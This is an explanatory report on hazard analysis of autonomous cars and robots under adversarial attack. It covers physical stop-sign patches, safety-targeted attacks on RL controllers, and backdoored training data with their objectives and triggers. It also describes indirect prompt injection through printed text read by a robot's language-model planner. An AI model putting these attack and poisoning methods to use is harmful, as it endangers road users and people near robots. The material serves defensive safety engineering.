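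ATLAS has recently grown mostly in areas other than cyber-physical systems. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a project with industry, and they emphasise AI agents and large language models. Five of the sixteen organisations they thank are banks, and none is a carmaker.

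ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity grade: feasible, demonstrated or realized. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the grade describes the level of evidence behind a technique's use, and "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades help analysts decide which scenarios to examine first, but they don't show how likely a technique is to work on a particular car.

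### Why the goal should be a hazard

Security researchers usually describe an attacker's goal in terms of the model. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists the goals of attacks on machine learning as making a model misclassify, copying it, finding out what was in its training data and degrading its performance. A safety engineer can't tell from any of these goals whether an attack could hurt someone.

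The share of images an attack gets misclassified does not alone determine whether it causes a hazard. Suppose a car takes 15 images of a stop sign as it approaches a junction, and its planner brakes after one "stop sign" report. An attack that fools the classifier on 14 of the images has a success rate of 93%, but the car still stops. Now suppose the planner waits for three "stop sign" reports in a row to avoid braking for false detections. An attack that fools the classifier on every third image has a success rate of only 33%, but the planner never receives three reports in a row, so the car doesn't brake.

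The hazard can occur even when the classifier labels every input correctly. Vassilev and colleagues list "energy-latency" attacks, which use inputs that make a network consume more computing time or power. At the stop sign, an extra delay of 1.5 seconds would leave too little room to brake gently, and a delay of about 3 seconds would leave too little for an emergency stop. Measuring the classifier's accuracy would not reveal this attack.

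The threat model should state the attacker's goal as an outcome, such as "the car enters the junction without stopping", so that the analyst can ask which errors, delays or omissions would cause it. The choice of goal also affects testing, because an attack designed to degrade a system's performance may do little to make it dangerous.

### Attacks on reward and attacks on safety

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed and tested an attack on controllers trained by safe reinforcement learning. Such a controller learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping to a safety rule. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning mostly tried to reduce the reward, but this one tries to make the controller break the safety rule.

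They write the controller's task as a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about signals over time:

Φ = F(goal) ∧ G(safe)

F means "at some point" and G means "at all times", so the machine has to reach its goal eventually and stay safe throughout. Each requirement has a margin, which is positive if the machine meets it and negative if it doesn't. Let A be the best goal margin so far and B the worst safety margin so far. The score for the whole task is min(A, B).

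Suppose a robot is 3 metres short of its goal and has come no closer than 0.5 metres to an unsafe zone. Then A is −3 and B is 0.5, and the score is the smaller of the two, −3. An attacker can keep the score low just by keeping the robot away from its goal, which is a nuisance but not a hazard. Driving the robot half a metre into an unsafe zone would lower B to −0.5 but leave the score at −3. An attacker who wants to cause harm should therefore try to lower B rather than the score.

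Jiang and colleagues tried this on four simulated systems: a point robot that had to reach a target without entering any of three hazard zones, a car that had to drive in a circle without hitting a wall, an electric motor that had to turn to a set angle while avoiding two others, and a bicycle model with a target speed and steering angle. Without an attack, the controllers broke the safety rule in less than 2% of runs. The attacker could change every sensor reading by up to a fixed limit. These are the violation rates at the highest limit, from 500 runs each:

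| System | Safety attack, white box | Safety attack, black box | Three older attacks, black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 74.6% | 38.6% | 6.8–11.4% |
| Circling car | 90.4% | 19.2% | 10.4–16.8% |
| Electric motor | 46.0% | 22.4% | 16.4–21.2% |
| Bicycle | 46.2% | 28.8% | 20.0–23.0% |

Two of the older attacks try to lower the reward, and the third tries to change the controller's actions as much as possible.

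Jiang and colleagues highlight the circling car, where their attack reached 90.4% and the older ones stayed below 17%. That comparison is unfair because their attacker knew the controller and the system's dynamics and the others did not. The fair comparison is between the two black-box columns. For the point robot, aiming at safety caused three to six times as many violations. For the car and the motor, the lead over the best older attack was only 2.4 and 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 500 runs. The safety attack did come out ahead on all four systems at all four limits they tried, so the evidence that it causes more violations is stronger than the evidence for how many more.

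In their further tests, on controllers trained with four other algorithms, however, an earlier attack that maximises the cost of safety violations did better than the new one under black-box conditions. At the highest limit, it caused violations in 47–54% of the circling car's runs, against 18–22% for the new attack. This supports the general idea of aiming at safety but not the new attack's particular method. An attack that tries to *raise* the reward caused violations in 22–28% of runs, compared with 9–14% for the three older attacks from the table. One likely reason is that the car earns its reward by driving fast, so an attack that makes it better at its task can also push it into the wall.

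In one other case, an attack on reward did the most damage. The controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and dropping the pole both lost reward and broke the safety rule. At a limit of 0.03, one of the reward attacks caused a failure in every run, while the black-box safety attack caused one in 46% of runs. If failing at the task is itself the hazard, it makes little difference whether the attacker targets reward or safety.

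The "black-box" attacker in this study is also much stronger than the term implies. It knows the safety rule, can read and change every sensor, and can train a stand-in controller in the same simulated environment. An attacker with that much access to a real car would probably have easier ways to crash it. The results are useful mainly as a warning that a controller that passes tests against reward-lowering attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks meant to cause a collision.

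### An attacker who plans ahead

In its white-box form, the attack by Jiang and colleagues looks for the most harmful action at the next instant, and they acknowledge that a planned sequence could do more damage. The attacker in the state-machine model by Choi and colleagues does plan, steering the car from state to state towards a target such as "stopped". If this attacker tries to force action a† in state s, the probability that the car moves to state s′ is

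T̃(s, a†, s′) = α(s, a†) · 1[T(s, a†) = s′] + (1 − α(s, a†)) · Σ P(a | s) · 1[T(s, a) = s′],

where the sum covers every action a available in state s. T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. P(a | s) is the probability that the car would choose action a if nobody interfered. The first term covers a trick that works and the second one that fails.

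The important quantity is α, the probability that an attacker can get the action they want in state s. If α is 0.4 for making a car slow down, and the car would slow down 10% of the time without an attack, the total probability that it slows down is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. α depends on the attacker as well as the components, so each threat model needs its own values. For example, the same camera should have a higher α against an attacker who knows its network than against one who is guessing.

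The attacker earns a reward of 1 in the target state, and the model discounts later rewards so that arriving sooner is worth more. The best first move therefore depends on the moves that follow it. Suppose an attacker can force a car to stop by either of two routes, each with two steps, and that one failed step ends the attempt. On the first route the steps succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, and on the second with 0.4 and 0.9:

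- First route: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Second route: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The second route is better for the attacker even though its first step is half as likely to work. It is still better if the attacker can retry a failed step without starting over, because the first route then takes about 4.6 attempts on average (1/0.8 + 1/0.3) and the second about 3.6.

(One sentence in the paper has the attacker preferring the route with the *smaller* α. This contradicts the formula and is probably a slip.)

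The model uses a fixed α for each state and action, although a real attacker might look at the scene before acting. It also assumes that a failed trick has no effect, when in practice it might make the car take some third action. The attacker has no deadline in the model, whereas someone at a stop sign has only a few seconds as a car approaches. Choi and colleagues discuss all three limitations in their paper, which is still work in progress and includes no trials on a real system. The values of α in their examples are assumptions rather than measurements. For now, the model mainly gives analysts a reason to examine sequences of states as well as single components.

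### Which attackers are realistic

The attackers in these two papers are skilled and well informed, but most of the real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe used simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, using methods such as masks, pictures of other people and deepfakes. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

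The best-known evidence on attackers' techniques comes from a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector. Of the 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. None appeared to have used the optimisation methods common in the research literature, which compute gradients to find how each pixel affects the model's output.

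This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The researchers looked only at samples the detector was unsure about, which would exclude an optimised attack that fooled it completely. Phishing and benefit fraud make money, while hiding a stop sign from a car normally doesn't, so people who attack cars may also have different motives.

Still, the economic argument that attackers use the easiest method that works seems right. For example, a person can stop a driverless taxi by standing in front of it, or make cars run a stop sign by putting a bag over the sign or taking it down. People may not notice an optimised sticker, and it affects only automated cars because human drivers will still stop. Unless the attacker cares about one of these advantages, analysts should expect the sign to be covered or removed instead.

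Even then, the person who puts up the sticker may not have computed it. ATLAS describes attackers who look for published research on a type of model and obtain existing implementations of an attack. If a skilled person works out a pattern that fools a common classifier and posts the file online, anyone with a printer can use it. The attacker's own skill therefore doesn't reliably indicate which attacks they can carry out, and the threat model should include whatever they could buy or download.

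Lists of known threats don't establish how common each kind of attacker is, because they show what researchers have studied more reliably than what attackers do. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats to machine learning: 55 from research literature, 26 from ATLAS and 12 from a database of AI incidents. They call the ATLAS cases real-world incidents, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that several evasion cases in ATLAS were demonstrations by researchers that never led to real attacks.

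Robots that use language models may require even less skill to attack. The NIST taxonomy includes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will process, such as a web page or document. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's first practice scenarios for attacks on AI systems include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. If a robot's planner is a language model that also reads text in camera images, a printed notice on a wall could carry such instructions. The attacker would need no gradients and no access to the software, only a sentence that the model might treat as a command. A robot's threat model should therefore treat any surface its cameras can read as an entry point, and define the attacker's goal as a movement of the robot rather than the text the model produces.

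## Adversarial inputs as a cause of hazards

A sticker that makes a detector miss a stop sign in most photographs may not prevent a car from stopping normally. Whether the car stops also depends on a tracker, a planner, the brakes and perhaps a driver, and most early researchers left all of these out of their tests. Tests that include them give very different attack success rates, so an analyst needs to know which components a published rate covers.

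### A formal definition

Let f be the trained component, x an image and y the correct report for that image. A loss L(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the report gets worse. An attacker who can change the image by at most ε looks for the change δ that does the most damage:

δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The altered image x + δ* is the adversarial input. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for example as the largest change to any pixel value. If ε is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of the scale, which a person would hardly notice. Attackers rarely find the true maximum, but any change within the limit that produces the wrong report is enough.

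This definition suits someone who can edit images inside the car and compute a new change for each one. Someone with a sticker has to choose a single pattern in advance. As the car approaches, the sign grows in the image, tilts and passes through shade, and the pattern has to keep working. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write the resulting image as A(x, p, τ), where A places pattern p in scene x, and τ stands for the scale, rotation, viewpoint and light. The attacker then looks for the pattern with the highest average loss:

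p* = argmax E_τ[L(f(A(x, p, τ)), y)], over all patterns p that the attacker could make and attach

E_τ is the average over the conditions the attacker expects. The limit is also different, since a sticker can change the pixels it covers as much as the printer allows but can't change the rest of the image. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that physical attacks usually need much larger changes than digital ones, because they have to work despite the camera's limitations, distortions of shape and changes in lighting. The first such attack on sign classifiers was RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues.

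An attack is weaker when it has to use one fixed pattern. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested attacks on planners that turn camera images directly into a route. When the changes to the image were recomputed for every frame, 38.4% of the planned routes ended in a collision, compared with 13.6% for a fixed patch.

### Other causes of the same wrong report

Sensor spoofing feeds a false signal into the sensor without changing the scene. *AD²* (2026) simulated this kind of attack on cameras and found that disturbing only some of the images badly degraded the driving. An investigator can often distinguish spoofing from a physical change to the scene, such as a sticker, by photographing the scene with another camera. The photograph will show the sticker, but not interference injected into the car's own camera.

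Fog, glare and dirt are examples of natural corruption, and a regional sign that the developers forgot is an example of an input unlike the training data. An adversarial poster may also be unlike the training data, so the categories overlap. The poster is adversarial because somebody selected it for its effect on the component.

A sticker also hides part of the sign, and a detector might miss the sign for that reason alone. Good experiments therefore also test stickers without an adversarial pattern. Zhu and colleagues covered part of each object in a standard image collection with different patches and scored three detectors by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with missed and false detections. The average score was 54 with grey patches, 56 with random noise, 50 with white patches and 28 with their optimised pattern. They give no score for images without a patch,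 so it isn't clear how much the grey, noise and white patches lowered the score. In *Off the Rails*, a patch with a random texture left collision rates unchanged.

If a blank sticker disrupts the system as effectively as an optimised one, the analyst should record a functional insufficiency that graffiti could also trigger. The threat model then does not need to assume a skilled attacker.

### From a wrong label to a missed stop

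*Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests whether pedestrians in patterned shirts can make a simulated car falsely detect a stop sign. Its model-level evaluation measures only the detector's output, while its system-level evaluation checks whether the car stops. The two results can differ depending on what happens after detection.

A tracker links detections of the same object across images. It typically creates a record after a few detections in a row and deletes it after a set number of misses in a row. One published setting deletes the record after 6 misses and another after 40. The car approaching the stop sign travels at 13.9 metres per second and takes ten images a second, so it covers 8 metres during 6 misses and 56 metres during 40. With the second setting, a few early detections would keep the sign on record for nearly the whole approach.

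The result also depends on how many reports the planner waits for and how much road the car needs to stop.

The sticker usually leaves the sign readable to people, so a driver might still prevent the hazard. But a driver who trusts the car may notice the problem only when it fails to slow down. At 50 km/h, gentle braking should start 32 metres from the line. If the driver realises at that point that the car isn't braking, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds uses up 21 metres and an emergency stop another 12, so the car stops about a metre past the line. The reaction time is illustrative, and noticing that something hasn't happened probably takes longer. The evidence on steering is similar. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms (2026)* cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's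 reaction time.

### Attacks that failed in the simulator

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often attacks on stop signs made a car break the traffic rule. They tested three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) in five combinations with four detectors. They printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from a driver's position at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, then calculated how often each detector found the sign in each distance range.

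They reproduced those detection rates in SVL, a driving simulator, by randomly discarding some of the simulated car's sign detections. The car also used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and established controllers. It approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

When the detectors were tested alone, the attacks succeeded in between 5.2% and 71.2% of images, averaging about 45%. But the car never ran the altered stop sign at any speed at which it reliably stopped for an unaltered one, because the detectors detected the sign while the car still had enough distance to stop. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the detectors found the altered sign in 90.4% of images taken 15 to 20 metres away.

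The figure of 71.2%, for RP2 against the YOLO v2 detector, also looks much less impressive beside the results for an ordinary sign:

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

Beyond 20 metres, the detector detected neither the altered sign nor the unaltered one, but the attack's success rate still counted every miss of the altered sign. By the same measure, the unaltered sign would have had a "success rate" of 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. An analyst who sees a high attack success rate should check how often the component misses the unaltered object.

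Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that determine whether the car stops. The success rate per image rose by only about a third on average, but the share of runs with a violation rose from zero to about 70%. When the attacks targeted YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the car ran the stop sign in every run. The earlier attacks therefore failed because they targeted the wrong distances, and their failure does not establish that the car was safe.

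Even the original attacks sometimes worked under other settings. The braking distances in the main test correspond to hard braking, at about 6 m/s². The original FTE attack caused no violations with hard braking, but when the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. They also tried an existing attack that hides a pedestrian with a patterned T-shirt, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs before any redesign. Averaged over three detectors, the collision rate rose from 7% at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph.

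### Tests on four commercial cars

A simulator built from open-source parts may differ from a production car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the same three attacks on four production cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they developed each attack on two substitute detectors. Three attacks, two substitutes and five sign-recognition functions gave 30 combinations to test.

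The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunshine. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The tests therefore didn't show whether a car or its driver would have stopped.

Two combinations, one using RP2 and the other SIB, succeeded in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both types of sign. The other 28 combinations failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had fooled unfamiliar detectors 51.6% of the time on average. FTE had the best record of the three attacks and had worked on a commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

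Three runs are too few to establish a rate of 0% or 100% for any one combination. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time. The overall conclusion is firmer because it rests on 84 failed runs. The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

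If one car's stop-sign function fails every time, that result matters more to an analyst assessing that car than the average across all four, because better results from the other three do not make it safer.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is removed. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars treated the sign as present in every run until they had passed that place. Ordinary tracking usually keeps an object for less than three seconds.

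Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could have stored it. It makes a false sign easier to plant, since one success is enough. The researchers express this by dividing the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates in those segments, then:

- a hidden sign stays hidden with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ
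- a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

They applied these formulas to older attacks over the last 30 metres of an approach. RP2's success rate at hiding a sign from the detector it was designed for fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's success rate at creating a false sign was 87.6%.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the one car without memory resisted every attack, while two attacks fooled a car that has it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the substitute detectors probably matter at least as much.

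### A worked example with 26 images

A better camera would let the car approaching the stop sign resolve the sign from 75 metres instead of 60. For the car to brake gently, the planner still needs a report of the sign by the time the car is 39 metres from the line. The car covers the 36 metres in between in 2.6 seconds and takes 26 images. Assuming the car remembers any sign it detects, one detection is enough.

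An attack that hides the sign in 90% of images has to succeed 26 times in a row:

0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.0646, or about 6%

Now suppose that an attacker wants a stop sign to appear where there is none, with a pattern that works in only 10% of images. It fails overall only if it fails 26 times in a row:

1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.935, or about 94%

The attack that succeeds nine times as often on single images is therefore far less likely to affect the car. With the original camera and its 15 images, the probability of success would be 21% for hiding an object and 79% for creating a phantom. A longer camera range makes it harder to hide a real object from the car but easier to make the car detect one that isn't there.

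Both calculations assume that the images are independent, which is unlikely when they all show the same sticker. If all 26 images always gave the same result, each attack would succeed as often as it does on a single image, 90% of the time for the hidden sign and 10% for the false one.

The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose conditions favour the attacker on half of all approaches. The hiding attack then works in 99% of images on those approaches and 81% on the others, which still averages 90%. The false sign works in 19% of images on the favourable approaches and 1% on the others, averaging 10%.

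| Relation between images | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 94% |
| Half the approaches favour the attack | 39% | 61% |
| All 26 images give the same result | 90% | 10% |

Correlation therefore makes it easier for an attacker to hide a sign and harder to create one. An analyst who assumes independence will underestimate the danger of a hidden sign.

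*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an outdoor test in which a car approached a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres, then hid the sign in 78% of images from 12 to 8 metres, in all of them from 8 to 4 metres, and in 46% at closer range. The misses were correlated, occurring in runs rather than at random. A car travelling at 50 km/h would have passed even its emergency braking point, 19 metres from the line, before the patch took effect.

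Both studies of stop-sign attacks by Wang and colleagues treated detections as partly independent, the first by discarding detections at random and the second by multiplying the rates for separate segments. Their low figures for hidden signs may therefore be underestimates. The commercial cars also gave the same result in all three runs of every combination. The sample is small, but it suggests that an attack's success depended more on whether the pattern suited the car's detector than on chance in individual images.

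### Newer tests of speed and false signs

Wu and colleagues also tested a patched stop sign in a simulator that included the whole chain from camera to brakes. The car began to stop after detecting the sign in three images within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without a patch, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, an undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed more than half, even when the researchers had weakened the patch by partly matching its brightness to the surroundings.

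A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign. This simulated car took 20 images a second, so over 20 metres of road it would take 72 images at 20 km/h but 36 at 40 km/h. At the higher speed, it also needs more of that road for braking.

The most recent evidence from production cars about false signs comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make posters that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people don't. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the images for a real sign, and 41% thought such images were likely to appear in daily life.

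Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past the posters, ten times in each arrangement. Between runs, they moved the cars away and cleared their memory so that one success couldn't carry over to the next run. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that wasn't there. This is far higher than the 6.67% for hidden signs, which fits the argument about memory, but the two figures come from different attacks, cars and signs, so memory may explain only part of the difference. As in the earlier tests, they checked the cars' displays but not their braking.

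Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator. Their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of older attacks never did. One of these was SIB, the attack for which the memory formula gave 87.6%. They explain that the simulated car recognised the older patterns only at close range, too late to affect its decision. In a separate outdoor test, a detector recognised their poster from as far as 30 metres but SIB's from only about 15. One detection is therefore enough only if the planner still has time to act on it.

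Cars that read text may be vulnerable to a much simpler false sign. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) describes a driving model that, in simulation, drove through a crossing with pedestrians on it because of a sign reading "Proceed". By contrast, the article expects a self-driving car to brake for cross traffic even when a stop sign is hidden. Braking might prevent the collision, but the car would still have entered the junction without stopping, which is the hazard.

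### Recording the attack in a hazard analysis

"Adversarial patch" is too vague for a worksheet, because the same patch can be harmless at one speed and dangerous at another. The analyst should record what the attacker changes, the conditions under which the change matters, and the command that goes wrong. For the car with 26 images, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | Hidden stop sign | False stop sign |
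|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone alters the sign so that the detector misses it | Someone displays a pattern that the detector reports as a stop sign |
| Conditions | No detection between 75 and 39 metres; no mapped sign; the driver relies on the car | A detection early enough to act on; no check against a map; another vehicle close behind |
| Affected command | The planner doesn't command braking when the car needs it | The planner commands braking when it is harmful |
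| Evidence to look for | Consecutive misses before the braking point, at each approach speed | The greatest distance at which the detector reports the false sign |

The success rate in the worksheet should be the share of *approaches* that end in the wrong command, at a stated speed and with stated tracker and braking settings. If only a rate per image is available, the analyst should also record how often the detector misses an unaltered sign and whether the misses occur in consecutive images.

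The two columns also depend on each other, since a design change that makes one attack harder can make the other easier. Suppose drivers complain about phantom braking, and the engineers change the planner to require three detections instead of one. If the images are independent, the false sign's chance of success falls from 94% to 49%. The hidden sign's chance rises from 6% to 51%, because the attack now succeeds even if it fails on two images. The change makes the more dangerous attack about eight times as likely to succeed, though the engineers may see it as a comfort improvement.

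## Poisoned training data as a cause of hazards

An attacker who can alter the training data can choose a mark and train the classifier to respond to it, whereas an adversarial sticker has to exploit a weakness the classifier already has. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) point out in *BadNets* that this freedom lets the attacker choose a less noticeable mark, so a Post-it note on a road sign may be enough.

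### Kinds of poisoning and two look-alikes

General poisoning makes a model worse overall. Targeted poisoning makes it err on specific inputs the attacker chose, such as the stop sign at one particular junction, without anyone having to alter the sign. A backdoor makes the model err when a trigger is present, so the attacker can decide after training where and when to place the trigger.

Accidental labelling errors and tampering with a finished model can cause failures that look the same to a driver as those caused by poisoned training data. Qi and colleagues list labelling errors separately from data poisoning in their worksheets. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes an attacker who does not alter the training data but flips a few stored bits in a robot's model, so that it fails when a certain object is in view. Comparing the installed model with the approved copy might reveal this tampering, but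 auditing the training images would not.

| Cause | When the car misses a stop sign | Would an ordinary test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| General poisoning | At many junctions | Yes |
| Targeted poisoning | At the chosen junction | Only if the test includes that junction |
| Backdoor | Wherever someone places the trigger | Only if test images contain the trigger |
| Honest labelling errors | Wherever signs resemble the mislabelled ones | Usually, if the test labels are correct |
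| Tampering with the finished model | Depends on the change | Not if the tampering came after the test |

General poisoning is the least worrying kind for a carmaker that tests its models. Gu and colleagues note that a test on clean data would probably have exposed an attack by Shen and colleagues, in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time.

### The backdoor as a training objective

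Let f be the classifier, L the loss and y the correct label for image x. Let T(x) be the same image with the trigger added, y′ the label the attacker wants, and ρ the poisoned share of the training data. Training then looks for the parameters of f that minimise

(1 − ρ) · E[L(f(x), y)] + ρ · E[L(f(T(x)), y′)]

where E is the average over images. The first term is the clean part and the second is the triggered part. Together they are simply the average loss over the poisoned dataset, so an attacker who controls some of the data does not need to alter the training procedure.

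*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two parts for robots. Its attacker also runs the training and can therefore choose the weight of each part. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on robots, likewise has one term for normal performance and one for the triggered behaviour.

Ordinary accuracy stays high because most of the training images are clean. If 1% of the images are poisoned, the other 99% of the training objective is the same as it would be without the attack. The network can also learn to respond to the trigger, because doing so does not reduce its accuracy on images that lack the trigger. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their sign classifier that became active only when the trigger was present.

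Training on triggered examples can still interfere with training on clean ones. In one robot model, Huang and colleagues found that the updates for the two kinds of example conflicted 68% of the time when both changed the same parameters. Their attack lowered success on ordinary tasks by 3.8 percentage points on average, and two older attacks lowered it by 8.7 and 9.6 points. These drops are approximate because the figures for unpoisoned models came from other publications. A buyer could notice such a drop only by comparing the model with an unpoisoned one, which they may not have.

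### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a carmaker tests its classifier on 10,000 clean images and it labels all of them correctly. If the true error rate on such images were p, the probability of a perfect score would be (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

With 95% confidence, the error rate on images of this kind is therefore below about 0.03%.

This perfect score gives no information about how the classifier handles images with the trigger, because the test contained none. A classifier that misreads every stop sign with a yellow square could get the same score. Even a much larger test might not include the trigger. If one ordinary image in a million contained it, a test of 10,000 images would have a 1% chance of including one, and a test of a million images would have only a 63% chance.

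Researchers test for a backdoor by adding its trigger to a second set of test images, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) does with a small white square. A carmaker can't run this test without knowing the trigger.

### BadNets and the stop sign

The best-known early experiment is the one by Gu and colleagues in 2017. They used a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added a picture the size of a Post-it note to some of the stop signs and relabelled them as speed limits. They trained a separate network for each of three triggers:

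| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy, clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The average accuracy was comparable to the honest network's, as Gu and colleagues say, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. A tester who had an honest network and compared accuracy class by class might have become suspicious.

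The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph, but it showed that a physical object could trigger a backdoor trained on digitally edited images.

In a further experiment, the researchers retrained a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish traffic signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network retrained from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger. The backdoor had survived in a weakened form, and a customer who tested only on clean signs would have rated the compromised network higher.

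The attacker in these experiments ran the whole training process. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues remarked that the attack still worked with only 10% of the images poisoned. Many recent attacks work with a much smaller share of the training data poisoned.

### Umbrellas, cones and yellow helmets

Several newer attacks on driving systems use everyday objects as triggers. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack on an object detector became more successful as the share of poisoned training data grew, but its success levelled off once that share passed 0.9%. Ordinary detection remained stable.

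*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes an attack that uses traffic cones. The attack succeeded 57% of the time on 100 photographs taken by day and night on four closed roads. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the images lowered the success rate to between 45% and 49%. The rate was higher in simulation, so an analyst should not assume that a simulated success rate will hold on a road.

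*BadDreamer* (2026) poisons the training data of a driving system's "world model", a network that predicts how the scene around the car will develop. The poisoned examples teach the network to erase a delivery rider in a yellow helmet from its predictions, so the car does not plan to avoid the rider. The attack affected the planned route in 86.2% of cases. Poisoning 5% of the training data was considerably more effective than poisoning 2.5%.

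The same system also made errors on 24.6% of similar riders in blue and 31.4% of yellow bicycles. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, but the backdoor probably responds to look-alikes too. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger consisted of other vehicles' movements, and harmless movements that resembled it easily misled the driving agent unless the attacker also trained the agent to ignore them. That attack poisoned 10% to 40% of the training data, which would be hard for an outsider to achieve.

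People can accidentally activate a backdoor if its trigger is common. For example, if the trigger is an umbrella held overhead, pedestrians could activate the backdoor on a rainy day. Testing is also more likely to reveal a backdoor with a common trigger. If one ordinary image in 2,000 shows an umbrella held overhead, a test set of 10,000 will contain about five. The hazard analyst needs to estimate how often the trigger appears in the operational profile, as well as whether someone could place it there deliberately.

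Checking labels may not be enough to detect poisoned data. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack on a driving policy trained to imitate demonstrations. The attacker adds a red patch to some images in which the demonstrator accelerated and leaves the recorded action unchanged. These labels are still correct, but the policy learns to accelerate when it sees the patch. Poisoning 2.31% of the dataset gave the attacker control in about 100% of tests, and driving performance stayed close to normal.

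### Robots that follow instructions

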